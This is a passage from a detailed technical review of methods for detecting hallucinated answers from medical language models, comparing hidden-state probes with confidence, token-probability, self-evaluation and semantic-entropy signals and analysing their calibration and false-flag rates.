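To test the effect of writing style, the study kept the same 100 test questions and varied only the wording. One textbook item asks for the most frequent cause of right-sided heart failure, and its clinical-note version reads "Most common etiology R-sided HF?" AUROC was 0.05 lower on patient-style items than on textbook items, 0.08 lower on casual ones and 0.14 lower on clinical notes, an average loss of about 0.10. When Gemini instead of Claude rewrote 100 of the questions, the average loss was 0.08, so the result does not depend on Claude's wording.

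The average loss was 0.10 when the team picked the best layer for each style, but it rose to 0.16 when they chose the layer from textbook items alone. A hospital would face the larger loss if it built a probe from examination prose and used it on ward shorthand without first collecting examples of that shorthand.

With the layer fixed, training on all four styles recovered an average of 0.06 on the three non-textbook styles, and more than 0.12 on clinical notes for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. Textbook performance fell by about 0.03 at most. The benefit did not seem to come from variety itself, because a probe trained only on patient-style items did about as well when each style could use its own best layer. It averaged 0.728 over the four styles, compared with 0.729 for the mixed-style probe and 0.709 for the textbook probe.

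Medical specialty made less difference. A separate dataset assigns 351 of the 500 questions to 15 specialties. The team trained probes on seven specialties and tested them on the other eight, using textbook style throughout. Across five random splits, the average loss was 0.03.

However, detection was harder in some specialties than in others, with mean AUROC ranging from 0.86 in nephrology to 0.71 in rheumatology. Mishra and colleagues point out that kidney questions have distinctive terms such as creatinine, whereas rheumatology shares complaints like fatigue and joint pain with other fields. Rheumatologists are among the main prescribers of low-dose methotrexate, so a detector's average across all specialties could overstate how well it would do on the dosing question in this report's running example.

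Unexpectedly, AUROC was at least as high for rare diseases as for common ones in all 16 combinations of model and style. For Qwen2.5-7B on patient-style items, it was 0.88 for rare diseases and 0.75 for common ones. The team suggests that unusual disease names make right and wrong answers easier to separate. The evidence is thin because a keyword search found only 38 rare-disease questions, and only four of them were in the textbook test. The tests in other styles also appear to include reworded facts from the probe's training data. The results give no reason to think that probes are worse on rare diseases, but they don't establish that probes are better on them.

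### Questions from real patients

A model wrote all the patient-style items above, so the team also used the 84 questions that members of the public had posted online. For each one, Claude made a false version of the correct claim in the clinician's reply by negating it or changing one detail, such as a drug, a diagnosis or a number. The correct and false claims had almost the same average length, which removes word count as a clue.

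Without retraining, the probe scored 0.70 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.68 on Llama-3-8B, close to its scores on the patient-style items that Claude wrote. It scored 0.61 on Gemma-3-4B and 0.54 on Gemma-2-2B, the latter compatible with chance. The items with swapped numbers are the study's closest test of an error like a wrong methotrexate dose, but the team gives no separate score for them. The probe's scores may also be slightly too high. If it tends to treat negation as a sign of error, it has an advantage on false claims that Claude made by adding a "not".

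### The loss between examination collections

The largest loss came from changing the source of the questions. Mishra and colleagues applied their MedQA-trained probe, unchanged, to 500 questions from MedMCQA and 500 from MMLU-medical, the medical part of a widely used general-knowledge test. The mean AUROC fell by 0.12 on MMLU-medical, to about 0.65, and by 0.21 on MedMCQA, to 0.56. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, with an AUROC of 0.61.

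One possible cause was the format of the questions, since MedQA questions describe a patient at some length and MedMCQA questions are short. To test this, Claude expanded 100 MedMCQA questions into patient descriptions, raising their average length from 14 to 58 words, without changing either answer. For example, a question about a bite mark on a forearm became a case of a 28-year-old woman in an emergency department. The AUROC stayed at 0.56, which suggests that the format was not the cause. The MMLU-medical results also suggest this, because the probe did better on the short clinical-knowledge questions than on the long professional-medicine questions, which look more like MedQA.

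The team also ruled out style and specialty, because their combined losses would be less than 0.21. By elimination, it attributes most of the MedMCQA loss to how the examiners wrote the wrong options, which may be more tempting than those in MedQA, although the team did not measure this.

The rewriting may also explain the drop. The probe was trained on MedQA answers that Claude had rewritten, but the MedMCQA answers kept their original wording. When Claude rewrote the answers to the 100 MedMCQA questions as well, the same probe scored 0.73, close to its MedQA result. The probe may therefore have relied partly on features of Claude's answers, such as their length. Its score of 0.653 on the original MedQA options, about the same as its score on MMLU-medical, supports this. If so, moving between collections lowers the score by less than 0.12 or 0.21, but the starting score is lower too.

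Results from Vankadaru and colleagues also suggest that probes can transfer between the two examination collections. Their Llama probe trained on MedQA scored 0.82 on MedMCQA, compared with 0.86 for one trained on MedMCQA. The MedQA probe was used to assess how the model handled the question, not whether a planted option was correct. It was also trained on thousands of questions, while Mishra and colleagues trained their MedQA probe on 400. Transfer was much worse for BioMistral, at 0.65, and Meditron, at 0.53. Even Llama's examination probes scored only 0.61 to 0.63 on the expert-labelled PubMedQA questions, compared with 0.83 for a probe trained on those questions. A hospital should therefore test a probe on its own questions before relying on it, even if the published score came from medical data.

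### Benchmarks that give the answer away

The clues in these two studies are part of a wider problem. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) re-evaluated 22 detectors on six public datasets, using open-weight models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. In four of the datasets, the prompt contained both a correct and a hallucinated answer. A detector could score well by picking up differences between the two texts, regardless of whether the model itself distinguished the correct answer from the hallucinated one.

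The researchers measured this effect with a simple comparison of the words in the answers, without access to the model. This comparison had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular general dataset. They also tested their own probe, DRIFT (unrelated to the paper of that name by Bhatnagar and colleagues), which uses changes in the hidden state between layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval in the usual format, but its score fell to 0.62 when the model had to write its own answers.

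DRIFT and SAPLMA performed best. SAPLMA is Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 design, tested here in a simplified version with logistic regression. Both detectors learn from labelled errors and use hidden states from upper layers. On HaluBench, a mixed set of questions and answers without the paired-answer format, each had an AUROC of 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B and averaged 0.88 over twelve models. Well-known detectors that need no labelled errors, such as HaloScope and MIND, reached only 0.67 on HaluBench. On RAGTruth, which tests answers based on supplied documents, SAPLMA and DRIFT were no better than chance.

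The medical part of the study is hard to interpret. On MedHallu, a set of medical questions, the two best detectors, SAPLMA and DRIFT, scored 0.57 and 0.55, while the word comparison scored 0.71. These scores may not show that the detectors fail in medicine, because MedHallu is one of the four datasets with both answers in the prompt, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu give those datasets no weight in their conclusions. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. DRIFT's score on MedHallu is 0.55 in the main results and 0.89 in a later check, and the word comparison's score on HaluBench is 0.77 in one place and about 0.50 in another. If the higher HaluBench figure is right, part of the detectors' success on that dataset may also come from the text.

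*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with other detectors. No method was consistently best, and more complex ones had no clear advantage over linear probes. The paper suggests that detectors often rely on features specific to one dataset.

Neither of the medical examination studies puts both answers in one prompt, so the main flaw in *PARALLAX* does not apply to them. They still need the same remedy, because a probe's score means little without a comparison to what a detector could achieve from the question set, the answer's length or its wording alone. By that comparison, Llama's probe in the study by Vankadaru and colleagues holds up well, Meditron's and PMC-LLaMA's barely hold up, and the 0.775 reported by Mishra and colleagues looks less impressive.

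### What planted errors can show

A more basic limitation of wrong examination options is that the model under test might never have chosen them. Suppose a model, given a correct and a wrong option for each of 100 questions, would prefer the correct one 75 times, and a probe detects only which option the model prefers. If researchers test the probe on all 200 options, it will classify 75% of them correctly, and its AUROC will be 0.75. In use, however, the model writes only the answers it prefers. The probe would approve all 100, including the 25 wrong ones, and its AUROC on those answers would be 0.5.

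Real probes are probably not this limited. The Llama probe that scored 0.79 on MedQA predicted the model's own errors, presumably because the model's internal states differ when it is unsure. But a test with planted errors cannot show whether a probe detects this uncertainty or only recovers the model's preference. Mishra and colleagues found that on their two larger models, asking the model whether an answer was correct worked about as well as the probe, which fits the second possibility. They acknowledge they did not measure performance on errors a model makes by itself.

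*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) gives a reason to expect that some of those errors will be hard to detect. It argues that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, and only indirectly whether the answer is true. A false answer recalled through the same process as a correct one produces similar internal states. According to the paper, such errors are more common on well-known topics. Methotrexate is a well-known drug, so a model might recall "15 mg" and "once a day" the same way it recalls a correct dose.

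Exam questions also leave out many of the ways a clinical answer can fail. Each option is short and either right or wrong, whereas a real reply may be partly correct, be right for a different patient or omit a warning. Exam questions are still useful for controlled comparisons such as the style test, which can show that a probe loses accuracy on shorthand. But researchers cannot use them to estimate how many dangerous replies the probe would miss on a ward.

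### Free-text answers and larger models

The strongest test on free-text medical answers comes from Obeso and colleagues. On HealthBench, their linear token-level probes had an AUROC of 0.86 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.87 with Llama-3.3-70B. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of supported items, the probes found 58% of the hallucinated items in the smaller model's answers and 65% in the larger model's. With adapters, these figures rose to 68% and 71%.

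This is encouraging, because the models wrote the answers themselves and the probes had no special medical training. But the test covered only individual items, which is a narrower task than judging a whole answer, and it relied on imperfect automatic labels. A long reply with 40 supported items would get about four false flags at that threshold. Neither the labels nor the scores measure whether the advice as a whole was safe.

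Jafar and colleagues also tested probes on free-text medical answers, but theirs averaged only 0.62. Several differences could explain the gap: their probes used only the question, the model had 4 billion parameters, and each score covered a whole answer. Nobody has varied these factors separately on the same clinical questions, so it is unclear which matters most.

Larger models may give a stronger signal, but the medical evidence for this is limited. In the textbook test by Mishra and colleagues, AUROC rose steadily as models grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, though the confidence intervals overlapped. On HealthBench, increasing model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised the linear probe's AUROC by less than 0.02.

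The largest model in these medical tests, Llama-3.3-70B, was released in December 2024. No published study has tested hidden-state probes on medical answers from today's leading commercial models, or on physician-graded free-text answers that clinicians received during patient care.

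## Do hidden states reveal more than the model's words and probabilities?

A probe needs access to the model's internals and a large set of labeled answers, so it is worth having only if it finds errors that can't be detected from the model's outputs, which are easier to obtain. These outputs are the text of the answer, the probabilities of its tokens, and the answers the model gives when asked the same question again.

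*Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) applies three of these methods to one case. A patient reports stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, and the model answers "appendicitis". The tokens in that word have an average probability of 76%. Of 15 repeated answers, 10 are appendicitis, an agreement of 67%. When prompted to analyse the case and rate its confidence, the model replies 60%. All three numbers are meant to estimate the chance that the diagnosis is right, but they rest on different evidence and fail in different ways.

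### Stated confidence

Any chatbot can be asked how sure it is, which takes only a few extra words. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 models and 655 licensing-examination questions, each in three wordings. The models' mean confidence was 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong. No model's gap exceeded six percentage points, so no threshold would have separated right answers from wrong ones well. Weaker models also tended to report higher confidence. Qwen2-7B was right 46% of the time and averaged 76% confidence, while GPT-4o was right 74% of the time and averaged 63%.

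*Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* (2025) found that four systems, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3, also gave high confidence scores to between 88% and 94% of their wrong answers. Neither study covers today's leading models, which may do better.

Stated confidence sometimes performs slightly better than token probability. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that classify images of bowel tissue. On images from an outside source, Gemma-3's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.69 for token probability. But MedGemma, a related medical model, gave the same confidence value 96% of the time, so its stated confidence can't rank most of its answers against each other.

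### Token probabilities

The model computes a probability for every token it writes, so this signal needs no extra computation where the provider shares it. However, it is hard to combine many probabilities into one score. In the stomach-pain case, the model wrote "appendicitis" as the tokens "append", "icit" and "is", with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and 1.00. The last two are high because little else can follow "append" there, so they carry almost no information about the diagnosis. Multiplying the three gives the probability of the whole word, 0.31, which is far less reassuring than their average of 0.76. In the methotrexate answer, the informative number is the probability of "day" rather than "week", and averaging over the whole sentence would obscure it.

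Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the answer is a single letter. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen letter predicted whether its answer to a medical examination question was correct, with an AUROC of 0.82 for GPT-4, 0.84 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.87 for GPT-4o. The best probe that Vankadaru and colleagues trained on MedQA scored 0.79. The models and questions differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but they show roughly what a probe has to beat. Customers also cannot probe GPT-4o, because it is a closed model and they have no access to its hidden states.

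The signal is less useful for diagnoses in free text. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports* (2026) used perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a model, to score lists of possible diagnoses for 392 published cases. The correct diagnosis had a lower perplexity than the average wrong one in about 90% of lists, but it had the lowest perplexity in only about a quarter of them. A doctor who trusted the diagnosis with the lowest perplexity would usually have been misled.

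### Asking the model whether its answer is true

In self-evaluation, often written P(True), software shows the model a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. It then ignores the reply and reads the probabilities of the two possible replies:

P(True) = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If "Yes" has a probability of 0.45 and "No" has 0.15, the score is 0.45/0.60, or 0.75. This score can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas models that state their confidence as a percentage often repeat the same few numbers. Farquhar and colleagues used a more elaborate version that first shows the model several of its other answers and up to 20 solved examples.

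### Semantic entropy

Repeated answers are hard to count because the same advice can take many forms. A program that compares text would treat "once a week" and "every seven days" as a disagreement. Semantic entropy solves this by grouping the answers by meaning first. A language model checks each pair, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. The score is then

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

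where the sum runs over the groups and p(c) is the share of answers in group c. This is the discrete version, which needs only text. The full version weights each answer by its token probabilities, and Farquhar and colleagues found that the two performed similarly.

Suppose a model answers the methotrexate question ten times. Six answers mean "once a week", three mean "once a day" and one means "twice a week". The shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23, or 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed.

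The score applies to the question as a whole rather than to the particular answer on the screen. If six answers had said "once a day" and three "once a week", the entropy would still be 0.90. The program can also group answers incorrectly. In one of Farquhar's examples, it separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, which made the entropy too high. It might likewise separate "once a week" from "once a week, on Mondays".

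Farquhar and colleagues reported a mean AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy, 0.70 for self-evaluation and 0.69 for a classifier that used hidden states. They averaged across 30 combinations of models and question sets, with one question set from the life sciences. The comparison may understate how well probes can perform, because the classifier read only the final hidden state, although the best layer usually comes earlier, and had just 400 training questions per set. Obeso and colleagues, who trained their probes on long answers, found that probes outperformed semantic entropy on HealthBench. Which method does better probably depends on the length of the answers and on how much labelled data the probe has.

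### Semantic entropy in radiology

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, applied the method to two closed models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They asked each model 706 questions about medical images, 15 times each, and discarded the questions with high entropy. They used base-10 logarithms, which would put the entropy of the methotrexate example at 0.39. At a threshold of 0.3, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% to 76.3%, but only 334 questions remained. For GPT-4.1, 499 questions remained, and the study reports that accuracy rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, although combining its results for the two datasets gives 68.3%.

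Much of the gain came from dropping most of the questions about abnormalities, the hardest topic. The larger dataset had 125 questions each on the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o's accuracy was 70% to 82% on the first three topics and 14% on abnormalities. The filter kept 114 of the questions about scan type but only 11 about abnormalities. Even if accuracy within each topic had stayed the same, this new mix would have raised overall accuracy from 59% to about 73%. The actual figure was 79%, so roughly two thirds of the improvement came from the mix. Refusing questions that a model usually gets wrong is sensible, but radiologists need more help with abnormalities than with identifying organs.

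GPT-4.1 also gave many consistent wrong answers. Its answers to 31 abnormality questions passed the filter, but only three were right. In one example from GPT-4o, all 15 answers gave the same wrong type of scan, so the entropy was zero.

### How much hidden states add

Comparing a probe with one alternative at a time can overstate its value, because a hospital could combine the alternatives. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) therefore combined them before adding a probe. They trained a separate classifier on each of five kinds of evidence: the answer's identity, its surface features such as length, its text, the prompt, and a set of signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. Another classifier merged the five scores into one. They then added a sixth score, from a probe on hidden states, and measured the change in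 AUROC on the same test answers.

Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B answered cybersecurity questions in two tasks. In the open-recall task, the models had to give the catalogue number of an attack technique or software weakness from its description. An answer counted as wrong if it contained a number not in the catalogue. The other task was multiple choice.

| Task and model | Output-side evidence | Probe alone | Both | Gain |
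|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open recall, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Open recall, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

The study's headline gains are about 0.004 for open recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. On open recall, the probe was almost redundant despite an AUROC above 0.9. For Qwen, a classifier given only the catalogue numbers reached 0.98, which left little room for improvement. It scored this high partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test data.

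The multiple-choice result is more favourable to probes. A gain of 0.039 means that about four more of every 100 pairs of one wrong and one right answer are ranked correctly. The probe alone also did slightly better than all the output-side evidence combined, including repeated sampling. But the gain depends on how thorough the baseline is. Llama usually explained its choices, and when Li and colleagues left those explanations out of the baseline, the gain appeared to be 0.060.

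These figures may not apply to medicine, because clinical questions rarely have a fixed list of options or an answer that a catalogue can rule out, and both models are small. The method can still be used in medicine, but none of the medical probe studies has used it.

### The closest medical comparison

Mishra and colleagues compared their probe separately with three output-side methods on their rewritten examination answers. Averaged over the four writing styles, the probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of agreement between samples. The team tested a weak version of the agreement method, with only three samples, so its score could take just four values and many answers must have tied. The probe's AUROC was 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of token entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

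Self-evaluation was a much stronger baseline. The probe beat it by 0.05 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.04 on Gemma-3-4B, tied with it on Llama-3-8B, and was within 0.01 of it on Qwen2.5-7B. On clinical notes, where the probe was weakest, self-evaluation did better than the probe on all four models. It also needs no marked answers for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that self-evaluation improved with model size, so the probe's lead on small models may not hold for large ones.

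Mishra and colleagues argue that the probe's one remaining advantage is that it reads the hidden state before the model generates an answer. In their test, however, the prompt already contained the medical answer, and the model only had to generate "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" came from the same pass through the model, so the probe saved almost no time.

### When the wording carries the signal

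Hidden states can also contain information that the model fails to state. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, looked for such information in 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The study examined the strength of the evidence behind a clinical claim, graded from high to very low, rather than whether the claim was true. A treatment supported by several large trials would rank above one supported by a single small study.

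Linear probes trained on about 14,000 graded claims had a median AUROC of 0.718. They picked the right one of four grades 47% of the time. When prompted for the grade themselves, the models had a median accuracy of 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding eight solved examples to the prompt did not help.

The probes seem to have learned mostly which vocabulary goes with which grade, rather than detecting knowledge the models cannot express. In a control experiment, a classifier that saw only the words and letter patterns of each claim scored 0.789, higher than the probe on any model. Adding hidden states to this classifier did not improve the result for any of the 22 models. The probes' score also fell to about 0.52 when Tayebi Arasteh trained them on two grading systems and tested them on a third.

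The comparison with stated grades also favors the probes. Most of the graded claims came from one database of trials, and their grades reflected each trial's rank within it. The probes could learn this scheme from thousands of examples, while the models had to guess it. The study is good evidence against relying on stated grades, but it does not show that hidden states are the best replacement. A hospital with enough graded claims to train a probe could instead train a text classifier on them and run it alongside a closed model.

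### Errors the model repeats

An error looks safe under repeated sampling when the model gives it every time. The table below shows AUROCs from Tan and colleagues' tests of several methods on these self-consistent errors and on inconsistent ones. Each range covers four models and two question sets, one on trivia and one on science.

| Method | Extra work for each answer | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
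|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | None | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| Self-evaluation | One short reply | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 15 more answers, then grouping | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the other question set | Almost none | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Probe, trained on the same question set | Almost none | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Same-set probes on two models | One pass through a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

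The probe's advantage is clearest on self-consistent errors, which the model repeats each time it is asked. The probe beat self-evaluation in all eight tests when trained on data from the same question set, and in seven when trained on data from the other set. Token probability performed close to chance, presumably because a model that always repeats an error also gives it a high probability.

The test probably overstates the probes' performance a little. Tan and colleagues trained separate probes for the two kinds of error, so the probes in the last column had learned from self-consistent errors only. A hospital's probe would learn from a mixture of both kinds, and self-consistent errors might be rare in it. Nobody has yet repeated the test on medical questions.

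A probe's training target also affects which errors it detects. According to Li and colleagues, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy from hidden states, which avoids the computation needed for sampling. Such a probe learns to give low scores to errors the model repeats across samples, so it is likely to miss the errors for which a probe is most useful.

### What each method costs

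Wienholt and colleagues report that semantic entropy costs about $0.72 and takes about six seconds per question, even with all the requests running at the same time. The 15 answers cost $0.11 and the 210 comparisons of their meaning cost $0.61, though a smaller model could probably make the comparisons for less. At these prices, a hospital network with 10,000 questions a day would spend $7,200 a day. Long answers cost more to check because the software has to split them into claims, write questions for each claim and sample several answers to each question.

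Stated confidence and self-evaluation require the model to generate one more short reply, while a probe on the answering model requires no extra generated text. *Grounding Probes* (2026), which runs its probe on a separate model, reports that the probe's calculation takes under half a millisecond. Nearly all the time is spent passing the text through the second model.

Checking every answer is practical for a hospital that has a trained probe and access to hidden states, but few hospitals would pay to generate 15 extra answers to each routine question. A probe can also score text as the model writes it, so the system can stop the methotrexate answer at "day". Semantic entropy can score an answer before the doctor sees it, but only after a delay.

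Unlike methods that judge a finished answer, a probe can score the risk of hallucination before the model starts to write. In medicine this early score is weak, so it may be good enough to decide which questions need a slower check, but not to approve an answer for use.

A system could combine methods by running a probe on every answer and looking up the doubtful ones in a drug reference. The comparison may give different results for answers drawn from retrieved documents, since the documents provide something to check against. Before paying for access to hidden states, a hospital should ask the vendor to run Li's comparison on the hospital's own clinical questions, with self-evaluation and a plain text classifier in the baseline.

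## Can the score be read as a probability, and how many flags would be right?

A probe gives each answer a score between 0 and 1, but with the medical probes studied so far, a score of 0.80 usually can't be read as an 80% chance of error. Developers can correct the scores using graded answers, but even then, most flags fall on correct answers when the model is seldom wrong.

### Good ranking with poor probabilities

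As a formula, the expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |e_b − p_b|

Band b holds n_b of the N answers. Their average predicted chance of error is p_b, and the share that are actually wrong is e_b. Suppose a detector scores 100 answers as follows.

| Answers in band | Average predicted chance of error | Answers actually wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.10 | 2 (4%) | 0.06 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 6 (20%) | 0.30 |
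| 20 | 0.90 | 8 (40%) | 0.50 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.06 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.22. The score ranks answers reasonably well, since errors become more common with each higher band, and the AUROC is 0.77 if ties count as half. But when a doctor saw "90% chance of error", the answer would more likely be right than wrong.

A low ECE doesn't prove that a detector is useful either. In the example, 16 of the 100 answers are wrong, so a detector that gave every answer a 16% chance of error would have an ECE of zero but an AUROC of 0.5. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the Brier score as the more reliable single summary. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of error and the outcome (1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right one), so lower is better. The constant detector scores 0.134. The detector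 in the table scores 0.194, which is worse, because its probabilities are misleading. Its ranking is still useful, since it would score 0.115 if it reported 4%, 20% and 40% for its three bands.

Sarfati and colleagues found the same separation in practice. In an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events, they compared a probe with the model's stated confidence. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, but the ECE was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated confidence, mostly because the model was overconfident at the top of the scale. Forecasts it stated with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time.

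A model's accuracy also doesn't indicate how well calibrated it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* compared several commercial models on medical questions. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration. Newer models have since replaced both.

### Raw scores from medical probes

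Mishra and colleagues measured calibration for all 16 combinations of their four small models and four writing styles. The mean ECE of the raw scores was 0.341. By convention, a well-calibrated detector has an ECE below 0.05, but none of the combinations had an ECE below 0.19. Because exactly half of the test answers were wrong, a detector that always gave 0.5 would have had a perfect ECE of 0 on this test.

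The likely cause is too little training data. Each probe learned from 800 items but had between 2,304 and 4,096 weights, enough to separate the training items almost perfectly and push the scores towards 0 or 1. In some combinations, nearly all the test scores were at one end of the scale.

This makes it hard to choose one threshold for different kinds of text. The probe scores the chance that an answer is correct, so answers below the cutoff would be flagged. For Llama-3-8B, the cutoff that best balanced catching errors against passing correct answers was 0.64 on textbook prose, 0.97 on patient-style text, 1.00 on clinical notes and 0.04 on casual language. A hospital that used the textbook cutoff would pass too many wrong answers in clinical notes and flag too many correct ones in casual language. The AUROC fell much less between styles, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC could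 miss this failure.

### Two ways to correct the scores

Both corrections the team tried use graded answers outside the probe's training data to fit a mapping from raw scores to observed frequencies. Neither changes the language model or the probe.

Platt scaling passes the raw score s through a second sigmoid, usually in the form

p = sigmoid(a·s + c)

where a and c are numbers fitted to the graded answers. With a = 2.47 and c = −1.11, a raw score of 1.000 becomes 0.795 and a raw score of 0.003 becomes 0.249. These match the corrected scores that Mishra and colleagues report for an examination question about p-values. The probe had given the wrong answer 1.000 for correctness and the right answer 0.003. Platt scaling made the scores less extreme, but the wrong answer still came out ahead. Correction of this kind changes the scale and leaves the order of the answers alone.

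Isotonic regression sorts the graded answers by score and fits a series of steps that never go down, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose four equal groups, in order of rising error score, contain 10%, 30%, 20% and 60% wrong answers. The middle two are out of order, so the method merges them and predicts 10%, 25%, 25% and 60%. The extra flexibility helps when data are plentiful, but with little data the steps follow chance variation.

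The table gives the ECE before and after each correction, averaged over the four models.

| Writing style | Raw | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.231 | 0.086 | 0.094 |
| Patient | 0.377 | 0.151 | 0.318 |
| Clinical note | 0.356 | 0.135 | 0.215 |
| Casual | 0.400 | 0.166 | 0.308 |
| Mean | 0.341 | 0.135 | 0.234 |

Mishra and colleagues suggest that isotonic regression did worse than Platt scaling because it overfitted a small sample. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation, since isotonic regression almost matched Platt scaling on textbook items and fell behind only on the other styles.

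The team also reports that 15 of the 16 combinations still had an ECE above 0.05 after Platt scaling. Small test sets could explain part of this, since each corrected score rests on about 100 items. If those items were spread over six bands, a perfectly calibrated detector would typically show an ECE of about 0.09 by chance alone. The corrected textbook scores may therefore be as good as a test of this size can show. The scores for the other styles are high enough to suggest some real miscalibration, but a hospital would need a larger test set to find out how much.

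### Scores from half-wrong data

Even perfect calibration on this test would not carry over to a clinic, because half of the test answers were wrong and a useful clinical model should be wrong much less often. Suppose a calibrated score gives an answer an 80% chance of error, or odds of 4 to 1. The odds of error across the test data were 1 to 1, so this score raises the odds fourfold. If only 5% of a clinic's answers are wrong, the same score raises the odds from 1 to 19 to 4 to 19, or a 17% chance of error. If 1.47% are wrong, the chance is about 6%.

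This adjustment takes one line of code, but it requires a good estimate of the local base rate. It also assumes that right and wrong answers each have the same score distribution in the clinic as in the test, which the unstable cutoffs make doubtful when the writing style changes. Grading a sample of the model's answers from the clinic and fitting the correction to those is more reliable.

### How the design of the probe matters

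*Probing Hidden States for Calibrated, Alignment-Resistant Predictions in LLMs* (Berkowitz, Kivelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better calibration result. Its method, PING, reduced ECE by up to 96% compared with the models' ordinary generated answers. Mishra and colleagues say that PING trains the probe for prediction and calibration together, and that the 96% reduction was on MedMCQA, the Indian examination set. They cite it as a reason to build calibration into the design from the start.

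The 96% is not directly comparable with the 60% reduction from Platt scaling because it is the best of several results and starts from a different baseline. PING's probes also answer the questions themselves, so their probabilities concern which answer is right, whereas a hallucination detector has to judge an answer the model has already chosen. Still, PING shows that hidden states can yield well-calibrated probabilities on medical questions, so the poor raw scores look like a fault of particular probes.

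Two studies from July 2026 had similar results, though neither used medical questions. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, compared types of classifier on five open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, with 600 training examples in each subject area. For probes that ran after the answer, logistic regression had an ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, 0.153 on logic and 0.224 on mathematics, while a neural network with one hidden layer had 0.331, 0.451 and 0.481. Kale attributes the difference mainly to overfitting. Calibration also improved with more training data. The average ECE of logistic probes ranged from 0.211 to 0.286 across the models with 25 training examples, and from 0.144 to 0.203 with 500.

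Sarfati and colleagues varied how the probe combines hidden states from many tokens. One design takes a weighted average and learns how much weight to give each token. Another, the covariance probe, measures how pairs of features in the hidden states vary together across the text. The two designs ranked forecasts about equally well, but the weighted-average probes were persistently overconfident. A covariance probe achieved the ECE of 0.044 without later correction, but its ECE rose to 0.140 on questions from an unfamiliar news source. In a test on competition mathematics, the model's own stated confidence, once corrected, was slightly better calibrated than the probe.

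A developer who picks a design by AUROC alone could therefore choose a badly calibrated one without noticing. Because calibration is sensitive to new material, a hospital also needs to recheck it after changing the model, the users or the type of question.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong, and a detector has an AUROC of 0.80. That is in the upper part of the range for the medical probes in earlier sections. The AUROC alone does not determine the number of false flags, so the calculation needs an assumption about the scores. A common one is that the scores of right answers follow a bell curve and those of wrong answers follow an identical curve shifted upwards. The AUROC then depends only on the distance d between the centres, measured in standard deviations:

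AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.80 gives d = 1.19. To catch 80% of the errors, the threshold must be 0.35 standard deviations above the centre of the right answers. 36.4% of the right answers lie above that threshold, so 346 of 950 right answers would be flagged.

| Threshold set to | Errors caught, of 50 | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Answers without a flag | Share of those that are wrong |
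|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag 5% of right answers | 16 | 48 | 25% | 936 | 3.6% |
| Catch 80% of errors | 40 | 346 | 10% | 614 | 1.6% |
| Catch 90% of errors | 45 | 510 | 8% | 445 | 1.1% |

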